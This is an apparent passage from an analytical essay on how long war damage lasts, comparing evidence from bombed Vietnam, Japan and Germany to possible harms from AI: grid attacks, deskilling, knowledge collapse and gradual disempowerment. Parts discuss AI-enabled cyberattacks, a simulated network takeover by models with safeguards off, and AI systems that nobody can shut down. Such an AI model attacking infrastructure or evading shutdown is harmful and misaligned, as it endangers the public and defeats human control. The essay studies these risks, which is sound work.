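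### Local government in South Vietnam

The places in both German cases kept a working government, but in South Vietnam, American bombing damaged local government itself. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, estimated this damage using a quirk in how the US Air Force chose targets. A computer combined answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score from 1 to 5, but printed only the nearest whole number. A hamlet scoring 3.49 appeared as a 3 and one scoring 3.51 as a 4, although their security was almost the same. Planners used the printed score when allocating air strikes, so hamlets just below a rounding threshold were more likely to be bombed.

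Hamlets on either side of a threshold were similar before they received their scores. They also did not differ during a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated scores but nobody sent them to planners. This suggests that later differences came from the bombing.

The table shows the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
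| Local government collected taxes | −25 |
| Access to primary school | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | −13 |
| Village had a communist guerrilla squad | +27 |
| Communist political organisation was active | +25 |

Bombing weakened the government that the United States was trying to support. It could also make further bombing more likely by worsening security, which lowered a hamlet's next score. Dell and Querubin think that strikes that hit civilians drove survivors towards the insurgents. They also compared neighbouring hamlets on either side of a military boundary. Hamlets under the Marines, who emphasised local security and development projects, had fewer attacks and better public services than those under the Army, which relied more on firepower. This comparison is weaker than the one based on rounding, because the Army and the Marines may have differed in other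 ways.

All these effects occurred during the war. The South Vietnamese state collapsed in 1975, so nobody can know how long its local offices would have taken to recover. Miguel and Roland found that heavily bombed districts were no poorer than others a generation later. Together, the two studies suggest that bombing can badly damage local institutions without lasting effects on income, at least where a new government replaces them.

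### Voting in Japan's bombed cities

Attitudes may last longer than institutions. In *Martyrs, Morale, and Militarism*, Inoue, Weinstein and Yamagishi (2025) studied how wartime losses affected votes for Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), founded in 1955 with rearmament as a central aim. They compared each city's support for the LDP with its 1928 vote for an earlier party that had also wanted a stronger military.

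No records show how many soldiers from each city were killed, so researchers estimated the number from the ratio of women to men in the age groups that the army had conscripted. The army formed regiments from men of the same area. Regiments sent to places with heavy fighting or famine lost many of their men, while most of the men sent to Taiwan or the northern island of Hokkaido came home. A city's losses therefore depended mainly on where its regiment served.

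Japanese cities that lost more soldiers in the Second World War later voted more for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), and cities that lost more buildings voted more for pacifist parties. The bombed cities regained their population relative to other cities within about 20 years, but both voting effects were still detectable in 2021, after most people who remembered the war had died. One possible reason is that families who returned could pass on their views to their children.

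Votes for the LDP are a rough measure of attitudes to the military, because people also supported the party for its farm policies and public works. Inoue and colleagues controlled for farm employment and government money for particular areas. They also found that after the LDP formed a coalition with a pacifist party, which made rearmament less likely, it lost support in the cities with many military deaths. This is good evidence that the military issue mattered to those voters.

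By one calculation, without the wartime destruction of cities, Japan's Liberal Democratic Party would have won the two-thirds majority in the lower house that it needed to begin changing the constitution. This assumes that the other parties would still have campaigned on the same issues, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

The study shows that the bombing affected politics for far longer than it affected population. Decades of political argument over whether to amend the constitution may have helped keep the attitudes behind these votes alive. The votes do not show institutional loss, however, since the voters were taking part in working elections.

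### Institutions rebuilt under occupation

Japan and West Germany are also the best evidence that institutions can recover quickly. The American occupiers organised a general election in Japan eight months after its defeat, and women voted for the first time. A new constitution, which is still in force, took effect in 1947, and the occupation ended in 1952. In the American zone of Germany, voters elected local councils and state parliaments in 1946. West Germany adopted the Basic Law, which is still Germany's constitution, in May 1949 and elected a national parliament that August.

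Some of these institutions had existed before the war. Japan had held elections under universal male suffrage since 1928, and the Americans governed largely through the existing ministries. Germany had been a democracy until 1933. Twelve years of dictatorship had destroyed its free press, independent unions and fair courts, but most adults over 35 could remember them. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him.

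Many officials of the old regimes also came back. The Americans barred about 200,000 Japanese from public life but had lifted most of the bans by 1952. They stopped Hatoyama Ichiro from becoming prime minister in 1946, but he took office in 1954. A West German law of 1951 gave most dismissed civil servants a right to return to government work. This brought former Nazis back into the courts and ministries, a serious injustice to their victims. It also gave the new state people who knew how to run a tax office or a land registry, which counts against Olson's claim that countries gain when defeat destroys old organisations.

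Most of the judges and officials were still in the country and wanted their jobs back, so West Germany could restore its parliament and courts in about four years. The universities recovered more slowly because most of the dismissed scientists were abroad or dead. Some science departments were still weaker in 1980 than they would have been without the dismissals.

Peace and outside support mattered too, as they did for the two countries' economies. The United States also spent heavily on building a state in South Vietnam, but it did so while fighting a rival that was recruiting in the same villages.

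### Whether non-physical losses last longer

A loss can last because its cause continues or because people cannot repair it after the cause ends. Only the second case shows that a loss is hard to reverse, so it helps to compare the dates of the loss with those of its cause.

| Loss | When the direct cause ended | Latest evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists at German universities | 1945 | 1980 |
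| Schooling in bombed German regions | 1945 | Adult lives of those affected |
| Jewish communities in Russia | 1944 | 2002 |
| Trade of West German border cities | 1990 | 1988 |
| Berlin's air hub | 1990 | Still in Frankfurt |
| Local government in South Vietnam | 1973 | During the war |
| Attitudes in Japanese cities | 1945 | 2021 |

The evidence from the border cities and South Vietnam is of little use for measuring recovery, because it comes mainly from years when the cause was still present. In the other cases, the effects lasted for decades after the cause had ended, considerably longer than most Japanese cities took to regain their population.

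Waldinger's study is the only one of these that measures the effects of physical and human losses in the same places and on the same outcome, so it is by far the best support for the claim that human losses last longer. The size of the shocks does not seem to explain its result. By its short-run estimates, losing 10 percent of its scientists would hurt a department about as much as losing 40 percent of its buildings. Some universities lost at least that share of their buildings, including Münster, where raids destroyed most of them. But the study covers three sciences in which a few exceptional people matter a great deal, and a factory or a town hall may be easier to staff.

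The other studies are harder to compare with the research on bombing. A 6 percent fall in earnings, a shift in votes and a lost airport hub can't be directly compared with each other or with a city's share of population. Researchers may also be more likely to publish studies that find lasting effects of an old disaster than studies that find none, so the published cases probably make lasting harm look more common than it is.

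Non-physical losses do not always last longer than physical ones. Unexploded bombs made physical damage last for half a century in Laos, while West Germany and Japan rebuilt their main political institutions within a few years. The evidence fits a narrower claim better, that recovery is slow when the people who could restore what was lost are dead, gone for good or settled into a different arrangement. Builders from anywhere can replace a burned laboratory, but Göttingen could not easily replace the mathematicians it had dismissed, and airlines had little reason to leave Frankfurt once their network was there.

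## Whether the evidence carries over to physical damage from AI

An AI system that wrecked power stations, ports or factories would cause the kind of loss from which Japan's bombed cities recovered. Unlike the mathematicians of Göttingen, most of the people who could repair the damage would still be alive and in the country. This suggests an argument that such damage would not last:

1. Cities that lost much of their physical capital to bombing usually recovered within a few decades.
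2. They recovered because certain conditions held.
3. Physical damage from AI would leave those conditions in place.
4. So the places that AI damaged would recover too.

The first step is mostly right for Japan, if "recovered" means that a city regained its share of the country's population. In Vietnam, the typical bombed district was no poorer than others 25 years later. But the West German evidence is mixed, and Laos is a counterexample. The step is even weaker for whole countries, which since 1946 have typically regained only part of their losses in the first years of peace. The precedents are therefore more encouraging for an attack on one region than for an attack on a whole country.

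### What the recoveries depended on

The second step is a claim about causes, and the evidence for it is weaker. The studies support or suggest six conditions, but researchers have tested only some of them by comparing places that met the condition with places that didn't.

| Condition | Evidence | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of harm ends | In Cambodia, bombed land was worse off than its surroundings where soft ground had left many bombs unexploded, but not on hard ground | Tested |
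| Most people survive | Hiroshima regained its population after mass death, but German municipalities did not make up for their dead soldiers | Tested, with mixed results |
| Skills and records survive | German science departments that lost scientists were behind for decades, while bombed ones recovered | Tested for skills, inferred for records |
| Undamaged regions supply goods and capital | Every bombed city had such regions, so there is nothing to compare | Inferred |
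| Government still works | West German cities regained part of their loss and East German ones did not, but East Germany had a working government with other aims | Inferred |
| People expect the place to return | In a model of Hiroshima, the centre recovers or fails depending on what people expect | Inferred |

The tests show that recovery suffers when a condition fails. The argument also requires that a place will recover whenever all six conditions hold, which the tests can't show because Japan and West Germany had other advantages too, such as an open American market for their exports.

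Some conditions for recovery may matter less than they seem to, since Vietnam's bombed districts recovered despite the damage to local government in the South. But a very large attack would threaten outside help and working government more than the other conditions, and the importance of both to recovery is only inferred.

### From one city to a whole civilisation

Some writers on global catastrophe use bombed cities to support the much larger claim that humanity could recover from the collapse of civilisation. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill does so in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to a summary of his chapter on collapse in a script by the video channel A Happier World, the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and at least partly destroyed 90 percent of the buildings. Within days a bank had reopened, some trains were running and the water pumps worked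 again, and within a decade the population was back to its earlier level.

The last figure depends on whether one counts from the wartime peak or from the smaller population present when the bomb fell. Regaining an old population level is also an easier test than returning to the old growth path. The trains connected Hiroshima to towns that still had food, building materials and people willing to move, so the quick return of services is as much evidence of the value of intact surroundings as of the city's own resilience.

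A Happier World also describes the much slower recovery of Rome, the first city to pass a million inhabitants. Its population declined dramatically in the fifth century and did not exceed its ancient peak until the 1930s. Unlike Hiroshima, whose country survived the war, Rome lost the empire it had been the capital of.

These writers also mean something different by recovery. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord lists "unrecoverable collapse", a world that has lost civilisation for good, as one kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and permanent dystopia. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* argues that this literature rarely defines recovery, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which it could cause its own collapse. Under either definition, a society that took five hundred years to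 rebuild would have recovered, even if the loss impoverished twenty generations. No study of bombed cities can support a claim about such a long process.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), considers unrecoverable collapse unlikely but not impossible. In a comment on A Happier World's script, he writes that it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. East Germany's bombed cities are a small example, because the country rebuilt its industry but under a government that decided where people could live.

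### When every city needs help

The main objection to using these cases is that every bombed city had an intact world outside it. To see how much this matters in the growth model from earlier, suppose a country has 100 cities of equal size, each with 300 units of capital and 100 units of yearly output per worker. If an attack destroys half the capital of one city, the other 99 can replace it by giving up about 1.5 units per worker, or 1.5 percent of a year's output. If it destroys half the capital of 50 cities, each of the other 50 has to give up 150 units per worker, or a year and a half of output. If it does this to all 100, no city can help another, and each has to rebuild from its own savings.

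*From Regions to the World*, a history of global crises since the third century, argues that earlier civilisations could fall while others carried on, but that the modern world is a single system. This makes a general crisis less likely but far more severe, and recovery from a true collapse would be unlikely. A paper described in *End time economics*, a post on the blog Existential Crunch, found it unclear whether a country would recover from even a single nuclear explosion, with outside help, because of the cost and the unpredictable effects on the surrounding region. However, the post points out that Japan and Germany recovered strongly from much more destruction than one bomb could cause.

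The usual reply is that no catastrophe damages the whole world equally. MacAskill makes this point about climate change, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022). He expects richer countries to adapt and writes that "temperate regions would emerge relatively unscathed". In a 2020 essay, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considers whether a collapse of civilisation would wipe out humanity within a generation. She argues that survivors would live in scattered groups facing different conditions, so a drought or an epidemic that killed one group would spare others.

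She illustrates this with 8 million survivors, about a thousandth of the world's population. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in only 8 groups of a million, it is 0.99^8, or 92 percent, though she finds it implausible that so large a group would be so likely to die out. The calculation assumes that the fate of each group is independent of the others, and Rodriguez warns that the true risk is higher if it is not.

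This is a good reply to the claim that a collapse would kill everyone, but it does not show that cities would be rebuilt within decades. Rodriguez concedes that people cooperate after ordinary disasters partly because they expect help, and that survivors of a global collapse could not expect any. She thinks those survivors would fight over the remaining supplies. She roughly estimates that existing stocks could support billions of people for no more than about a year.

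In a second draft, Rodriguez estimates how long it would take to regain modern industry. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and published it later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She starts with 10,000 years, her best guess for the time from farming to industry if history ran again, and shortens this to account for what survivors would inherit. Leftover goods and knowledge from books each make a modest difference, and population growth makes a somewhat larger one. The survival of institutions and values matters most, speeding recovery by a factor of 5 to 10. Altogether, she expects recovery to be 3 to 90 times faster, taking between 100 and 3,700 years.

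Without the factor for institutions, the same numbers give between about 1,100 and 18,000 years. So most of the optimism comes from the assumption about institutions, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. She has since come to think that long-term stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change.

Books seem to be the safest part of this inheritance. Rodriguez repeats a story from Ord's book about James Conant, the president of Harvard, who watched the first nuclear test in 1945. After the war, Conant asked Harvard's chief librarian about microfilming the essential record of civilisation and burying some ten copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because university towns would probably escape direct hits. Rodriguez counts about 700,000 libraries today in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear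 allies.

But books would not save every skill. Rodriguez notes that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though they could still study Roman buildings. She also accepts that much practical knowledge in medicine and science is hard to learn from books. Technicians now keep many working records on networked computers, where one attack could erase copies in many cities at once. Printed or offline copies would be a cheap safeguard against this.

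Archaeology gives another rough guide to recovery without outside help. Most population declines in early societies took between 100 and 500 years to reverse, according to research summarised by Jehn (2024). That is far longer than Japan's 20 years, but the range doesn't apply directly to a society with vaccines and fertiliser.

### A single attack on a power grid

Most attacks with AI would fall far short of ending civilisation. A criminal group might, for example, use AI in a single attack on a power grid that leaves a third of a large country without electricity. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network without human help. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the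 models extra access at the start. A real grid has defenders and equipment that a simulation leaves out, but an AI-enabled attack on one is no longer far-fetched.

The people with the skills needed for repairs would survive such an attack. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Staff still knew how to run the grid without its computers, so they drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours.

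Replacing broken equipment would take longer. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a buyer can wait years for one. If a few failed, neighbouring grids could lend spares or send power, but if several countries lost many at once, they would compete for the output of the same factories. The scale objection can therefore apply to a single kind of machine, even when nearly everything else is intact.

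The growth model predicts the immediate harm poorly because it treats all capital as interchangeable. A power grid is a small part of a country's capital, but most of the rest won't run without it. From 1944, Allied raids on German railways and canals similarly stopped coal from reaching factories that could still run. Efficiency rebounded quickly once transport worked again.

If output in the affected third of the country fell by half for three months, the country would lose about 4 percent of a year's output, not counting the cost of repairs. That is close to the average loss in the first year of a major war, but most of it would end when the power came back. The deaths would be permanent, and their number would depend on how long hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries went without power. The rest of the country could send fuel and food during a blackout lasting weeks. If it lasted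 many months, people would leave, as they left burned Japanese cities, though most would still have homes to return to.

In this case all six conditions probably hold. The country's government and most of its regions would be intact, and few people would conclude from a blackout that a city had no future. Full recovery is very likely and should take months or a few years, much less time than rebuilding Osaka took.

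### Attacks that continue

The outlook is much worse if the attacks can continue, either because the attackers are still free or because nobody can shut down the AI system doing the damage. Recovery then depends on rebuilding faster than new attacks destroy.

The growth model can show how such a race might end. In the earlier example, people save 24 percent of output, and each year the country needs to invest 8 percent of its capital stock to keep up. If attacks destroy a further d percent of the capital every year, output per worker settles at

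√(8 / (8 + d))

of what it would have been. (The square root comes from α/(1 − α), which is 1/2 when α is 1/3.) If attacks destroy 4 percent of the capital a year, output settles 18 percent below its old path. At 8 percent a year, it settles 29 percent below, about as large as the long-run loss from a 20 percent fall in efficiency. Physical damage can thus cost as much as a lasting institutional loss, for as long as the attacks go on.

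This assumes that people keep saving at the same rate, but they have little reason to build a factory that an attacker may soon destroy. If destruction of 4 percent a year also led people to cut their saving from 24 to 16 percent of output, the loss would grow from 18 to 33 percent. This fits what happened in real wars. Countries where fighting soon resumed barely recovered, and unexploded bombs held back investment in Laos for decades.

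Continuing attacks could also remove the outside help that Rodriguez's reply relies on. Suppose a country has ten regional grids, each with a 20 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together about once in ten million years. If the grids share the same software and the same flaw, an attacker who can bring down one may be able to bring down all of them, and the chance of losing all ten could be close to 20 percent a year. Unlike a drought, an attacker can deliberately target the regions that are sending help. AI makes this worse than earlier sabotage because many copies of one program can run at once, while a bomber crew could be over only one city at a time.

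However, people can keep a society going under repeated attack for years, as they did in Hamburg and North Vietnam. Rodriguez notes that civilians in the Bosnian War built floating generators out of car alternators. Practice may also help, since research that Jehn describes found that early societies with more frequent population declines recovered from them faster. Jehn worries that modern civilisation has had little such practice. But the early societies mostly faced hazards that did not adapt to their defences. Whether repeated AI attacks would leave a country better prepared depends on whether its defenders, who can also use AI, learn faster than the attacker.

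It may also be hard to know when the attacks are over. In August 1945, everyone in Japan learned within days that the air raids had ended, because the government had surrendered and the Allies had accepted. A family could return to Osaka, and a bank could lend to a factory there, without fearing more raids. After an AI attack, there may be nobody who can surrender. If investigators can't find the source, or can't prove that they have removed every copy of the program, the only sign of safety is a period without further attacks. Lenders might wait years before they trusted it, so even a single attack could delay rebuilding as if more were coming.

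## Institutional and epistemic losses from AI

AI could weaken institutions and skills without any attack, and people might not notice for years, whereas everyone knows that a power grid needs repair after it is attacked. A hospital might buy software that spots tumours, and a ministry might let a chatbot draft its rules. Each decision may be sensible by itself, but after twenty years few people may be left who can do the work or check how well the software does it.

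In the growth model, output keeps rising during a loss this slow, because technical progress adds more to efficiency each year than the loss takes away. If relying on AI in this way lowers efficiency by 1 percent a year compared with its old path, efficiency is 18 percent lower after 20 years. That is almost as large as the loss in the earlier example of a country whose courts stop enforcing contracts, and output per worker eventually settles about 26 percent below its old path. AI will also make many kinds of work more productive, which would make the loss even harder to see.

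AI may also stay in use after it starts causing losses. The air raids on Japan stopped in August 1945, but a hospital is unlikely to give up software that finds more tumours just because its doctors are getting out of practice. AI can also damage the institutions that would have to organise the repair. Japan's ministries survived the bombing and could help rebuild the country, but if universities gradually stop producing people who understand a subject, those same universities have to notice the problem and fix it.

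### Skills that people stop using

The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to detect adenomas. They counted only examinations done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. At the lower rate, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 examinations.

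*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives a 95 percent range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, based on 1,443 examinations. The underlying study compared two periods without a control group of doctors who never got the software, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way. The doctors were still using the software in other examinations, so the study can't show whether their skill would return if they stopped.

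Whether the software is worth this risk depends on how much it helps while it is on. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, randomised trials found that it raised detection, but more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this. Beginners may react differently from experienced doctors. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with the software later did better on measures of quality than those trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

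There is more research on students. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. One group could use an ordinary chatbot, another could use a version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers, and a third had only books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the hint version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the book group, while those who had received hints scored about the same as the book group.

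The students with the ordinary chatbot had probably let it do much of the work they needed to do themselves to learn. Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) describes a study of everyday use that supports this explanation. The study looked at an online mathematics platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Students can easily paste a text problem into a chatbot, but a problem with a graph is harder to enter. After the release, students spent less time on text problems than on graph problems. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests, where cheating was harder. A general decline in effort would not explain these differences, because it would have affected both kinds of problem.

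Other students learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to study an unfamiliar technical topic with or without AI and then write an essay. Those who used AI scored higher on tests of the topic taken without it, both immediately and a week later. AI also improved their writing, but among students who had mainly used it to draft the essay, this improvement disappeared when they later had to write without it. This last comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because students chose how to use AI.

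The Stanford review draws on 1,686 papers, of which only 52 met its standard for testing cause and effect. Walker, Fesler and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, wrote that the review found most AI tools do not help students learn. Schwartz (2026) came closer to the review's findings in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reporting for Education Week that some uses were more promising than others.

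None of this research has shown a lasting loss. The students who did worse usually took their tests within days or weeks of using AI, and nobody has followed them for years to see whether they caught up. The German children who missed school during the war earned less as adults. A single bad exam result in Turkey is weak evidence of that kind of harm, though a student who relies on a chatbot for all twelve years of school might suffer something like it.

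### A model of knowledge collapse

A few doctors losing a skill matters less if the profession as a whole still has it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how a whole society could lose knowledge because people rely on AI. (Daron Acemoglu also co-wrote the study of Russian cities after the Holocaust.)

In the model in MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. The paper gives the example of an investor, who needs to know about stocks and bonds as well as their own income, plans and tolerance for risk. Each kind of knowledge is more useful to a person who also has the other. People acquire both through the same effort, and what they learn adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. An AI agent can give people advice that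 fits their own situation, so they have less reason to make the effort. They then stop adding to the shared knowledge that good decisions also require.

A much simplified version shows how a collapse could happen. Suppose that the value of a person's decisions in a year is the stock of general knowledge, G, multiplied by how well they know their own situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who studies scores 1, but the effort costs them 30. Someone who relies on AI scores a, the accuracy of its advice. Studying is the better choice if

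G − 30 > a × G

Each year a tenth of general knowledge goes out of date. If everyone studies, they add 10 units a year, which is just enough to keep general knowledge at 100. With an AI whose accuracy is 0.5, a person gets 70 from studying and 50 from the AI, so everyone keeps studying. If accuracy rises to 0.75, a person gets 75 from the AI, so everyone switches to it.

| Years after the switch | General knowledge | Value of relying on AI | Value of studying |
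|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 70 |
| 1 | 90 | 68 | 60 |
| 5 | 59 | 44 | 29 |
| 10 | 35 | 26 | 5 |
| 12 | 28 | 21 | −2 |

By the first year after the switch, people are already worse off, with 68 instead of 70. But a person who went back to studying alone would get only 60 and add almost nothing to the shared stock. So nobody goes back, although everyone would be better off if they all did.

If the AI then disappears, whether knowledge recovers depends on the timing. Without AI, studying is worth the effort only if G is above 30. If the AI fails in year 10, people start to study again and knowledge slowly returns to its old level. If it fails in year 12, G is already too low for studying to be worth the effort, and knowledge keeps shrinking even though the AI is gone. The model therefore has multiple equilibria, like some models of cities.

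Acemoglu and colleagues show that general knowledge also eventually vanishes in the full model if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own effort. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off. The MIT Stone Center describes a remedy that bans AI agents until knowledge is back above the threshold, then permanently caps their accuracy. In the simplified version, a cap of 0.5 keeps people studying as long as G is above 60. A government that acted in year 10 would have to ban the AI for five years before it could allow the capped version.

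The danger the model predicts depends heavily on its assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model allows only humans to produce general knowledge, and that nobody has measured how readily people give up learning when AI can advise them. It also objects that the remedy is politically infeasible and that people have raised similar alarms many times before. The assumption about who produces knowledge is already wrong in mathematics and computer science, where AI now solves important open problems. In the simplified version, an AI that added 5 units a year would hold G at 50. If it added 10, G would never fall, and people would be better off relying on the AI than they were before.

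The model also treats each generation as identical people who all make the same choice. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real generations overlap and argues that including older people would change the model's main results about stability. If two-fifths of people in the simplified version kept studying no matter what the AI offered, G would settle at 40. Society would know much less than before, but G would still be above the threshold of 30, so the others would start learning again if the AI failed.

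The best-known evidence that people now share less knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* reports a 25 percent fall in sharing there. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that programmers know less, and a collapse of general knowledge is still a forecast. Programmers may get good answers from AI in private, and many of the missing questions may have repeated ones already answered.

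How people use AI to combine knowledge may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that gathers people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. In the model, if the AI updates too quickly, no way of training it reliably improves what people learn. Several systems that each draw on one community or topic reliably help, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse in at least one respect. This suggests that some of the risk comes from everyone using the same few AI systems, a problem governments could address without banning AI advice.

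### Governments and firms that need people less

Acemoglu and colleagues' model leaves out politics. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could loosen people's hold on the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
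2. People keep them in line deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and also without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one spreads. A company that grows rich through AI can use its money to influence laws.
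6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on people's unintended influence in the second step. Governments need people to earn taxable income, work in their offices and serve in their armies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend the vote. Firms need people as workers and customers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60 percent of American output has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of that output. People can afford what firms sell mainly because of the wages firms pay them.

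Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 dollars of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and 20 from firms that run AI. If a general strike halves what people pay, the government loses 40 dollars. If the shares are reversed, it loses 10 and can more easily ignore the strikers. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated weapons would need few people who might refuse.

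Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to states funded by oil. Such governments depend less on taxes, so they have less need of their citizens' consent and can pay the army and the elite to stay loyal. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil money, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers. Its case shows that strong institutions can survive one new source of money, but not that they would survive if the state hardly needed people.

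Pensioners are another possible counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend a lot on them because they vote. That suggests votes protect people even when the economy doesn't need their labour. However, workers who expect to grow old also support pensioners, and that support would be gone if nobody worked.

People might also notice the change and stop it, though Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would make this hard, because a firm or country that kept people in charge could lose out to rivals that didn't. Some remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income, people could live well, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

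A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects to the assumption in such scenarios that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The objection is reasonable, because mass unemployment would probably cause unrest long before AI did all the work, and governments might then restrict AI while they still needed voters and soldiers. But if people stayed comfortable as their influence shrank, there might be little unrest. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the economy could keep growing in the milder version of their scenario, so the usual statistics would not show the problem.

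The claim that the loss would be permanent is the hardest to assess. West Germany and Japan recovered politically soon after 1945 partly because officials whom the new governments needed had survived. Under gradual disempowerment, people would survive, but the state might not need them, and surveillance could prevent them from organising. No past case has combined these conditions, so historical evidence can't show whether the loss would be permanent.

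Nobody has yet measured a government becoming less responsive because AI replaced its taxpayers. To detect such a change, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI representatives that argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

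### How institutions adapt

Societies may be able to avoid some of this harm by responding as it appears. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) describes adaptation as a repeating cycle in which a society identifies a risk from AI, considers possible responses, carries out the best ones, and measures whether they work. The paper calls a society resilient if it is good at this. In the Polish case, hospitals would track how many adenomas doctors find without the software, try regular sessions with it switched off, and check whether detection recovers.

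*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure this ability. It notes that resilience can mean either preserving existing institutions or changing them so they cope better, that these aims can conflict, and that returning to how things were is not always the right choice. A hospital that responds by training doctors to supervise software, instead of restoring their old skill, might count as resilient in the second sense but not the first. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to AI companies and to agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many possible measures, such as plans for responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks and media literacy lessons, but considers current efforts uneven and largely untested.

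STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules in response to AI because authors were submitting papers they didn't understand. The program committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. The results may well be correct, but a proof that its author can't explain and nobody else has studied adds to the record of what is true without increasing the number of people who understand the subject.

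After long debates, the 99 members of the committee voted for new rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Everyone, including reviewers, may use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

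The committee calls these rules experiments, and it is too early to judge them because the conference is in June 2027. They did not prevent a large increase in submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, but its public list showed 1,665. There might have been even more without the limit of five, but reviewers still have about twice as many papers to judge. An author could also learn enough to give a good talk without being able to take the work further.

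Other conferences are trying different rules. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-written text for its 2026 meeting. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may now use AI to write if they disclose it and take full responsibility. It's encouraging that both conferences changed their rules within a year, but they are small, and their organisers can decide much faster than a legislature or a national school system.

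Journals have been slower to catch errors in research on AI itself. By late 2026, 39 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, had examined whether AI helps students learn, and all of them reported substantial benefits. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Patrick O'Neill, a community college teacher in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. One underlying study compared nursing students who studied three hours a week with an instructor using AI to students who had no study sessions.

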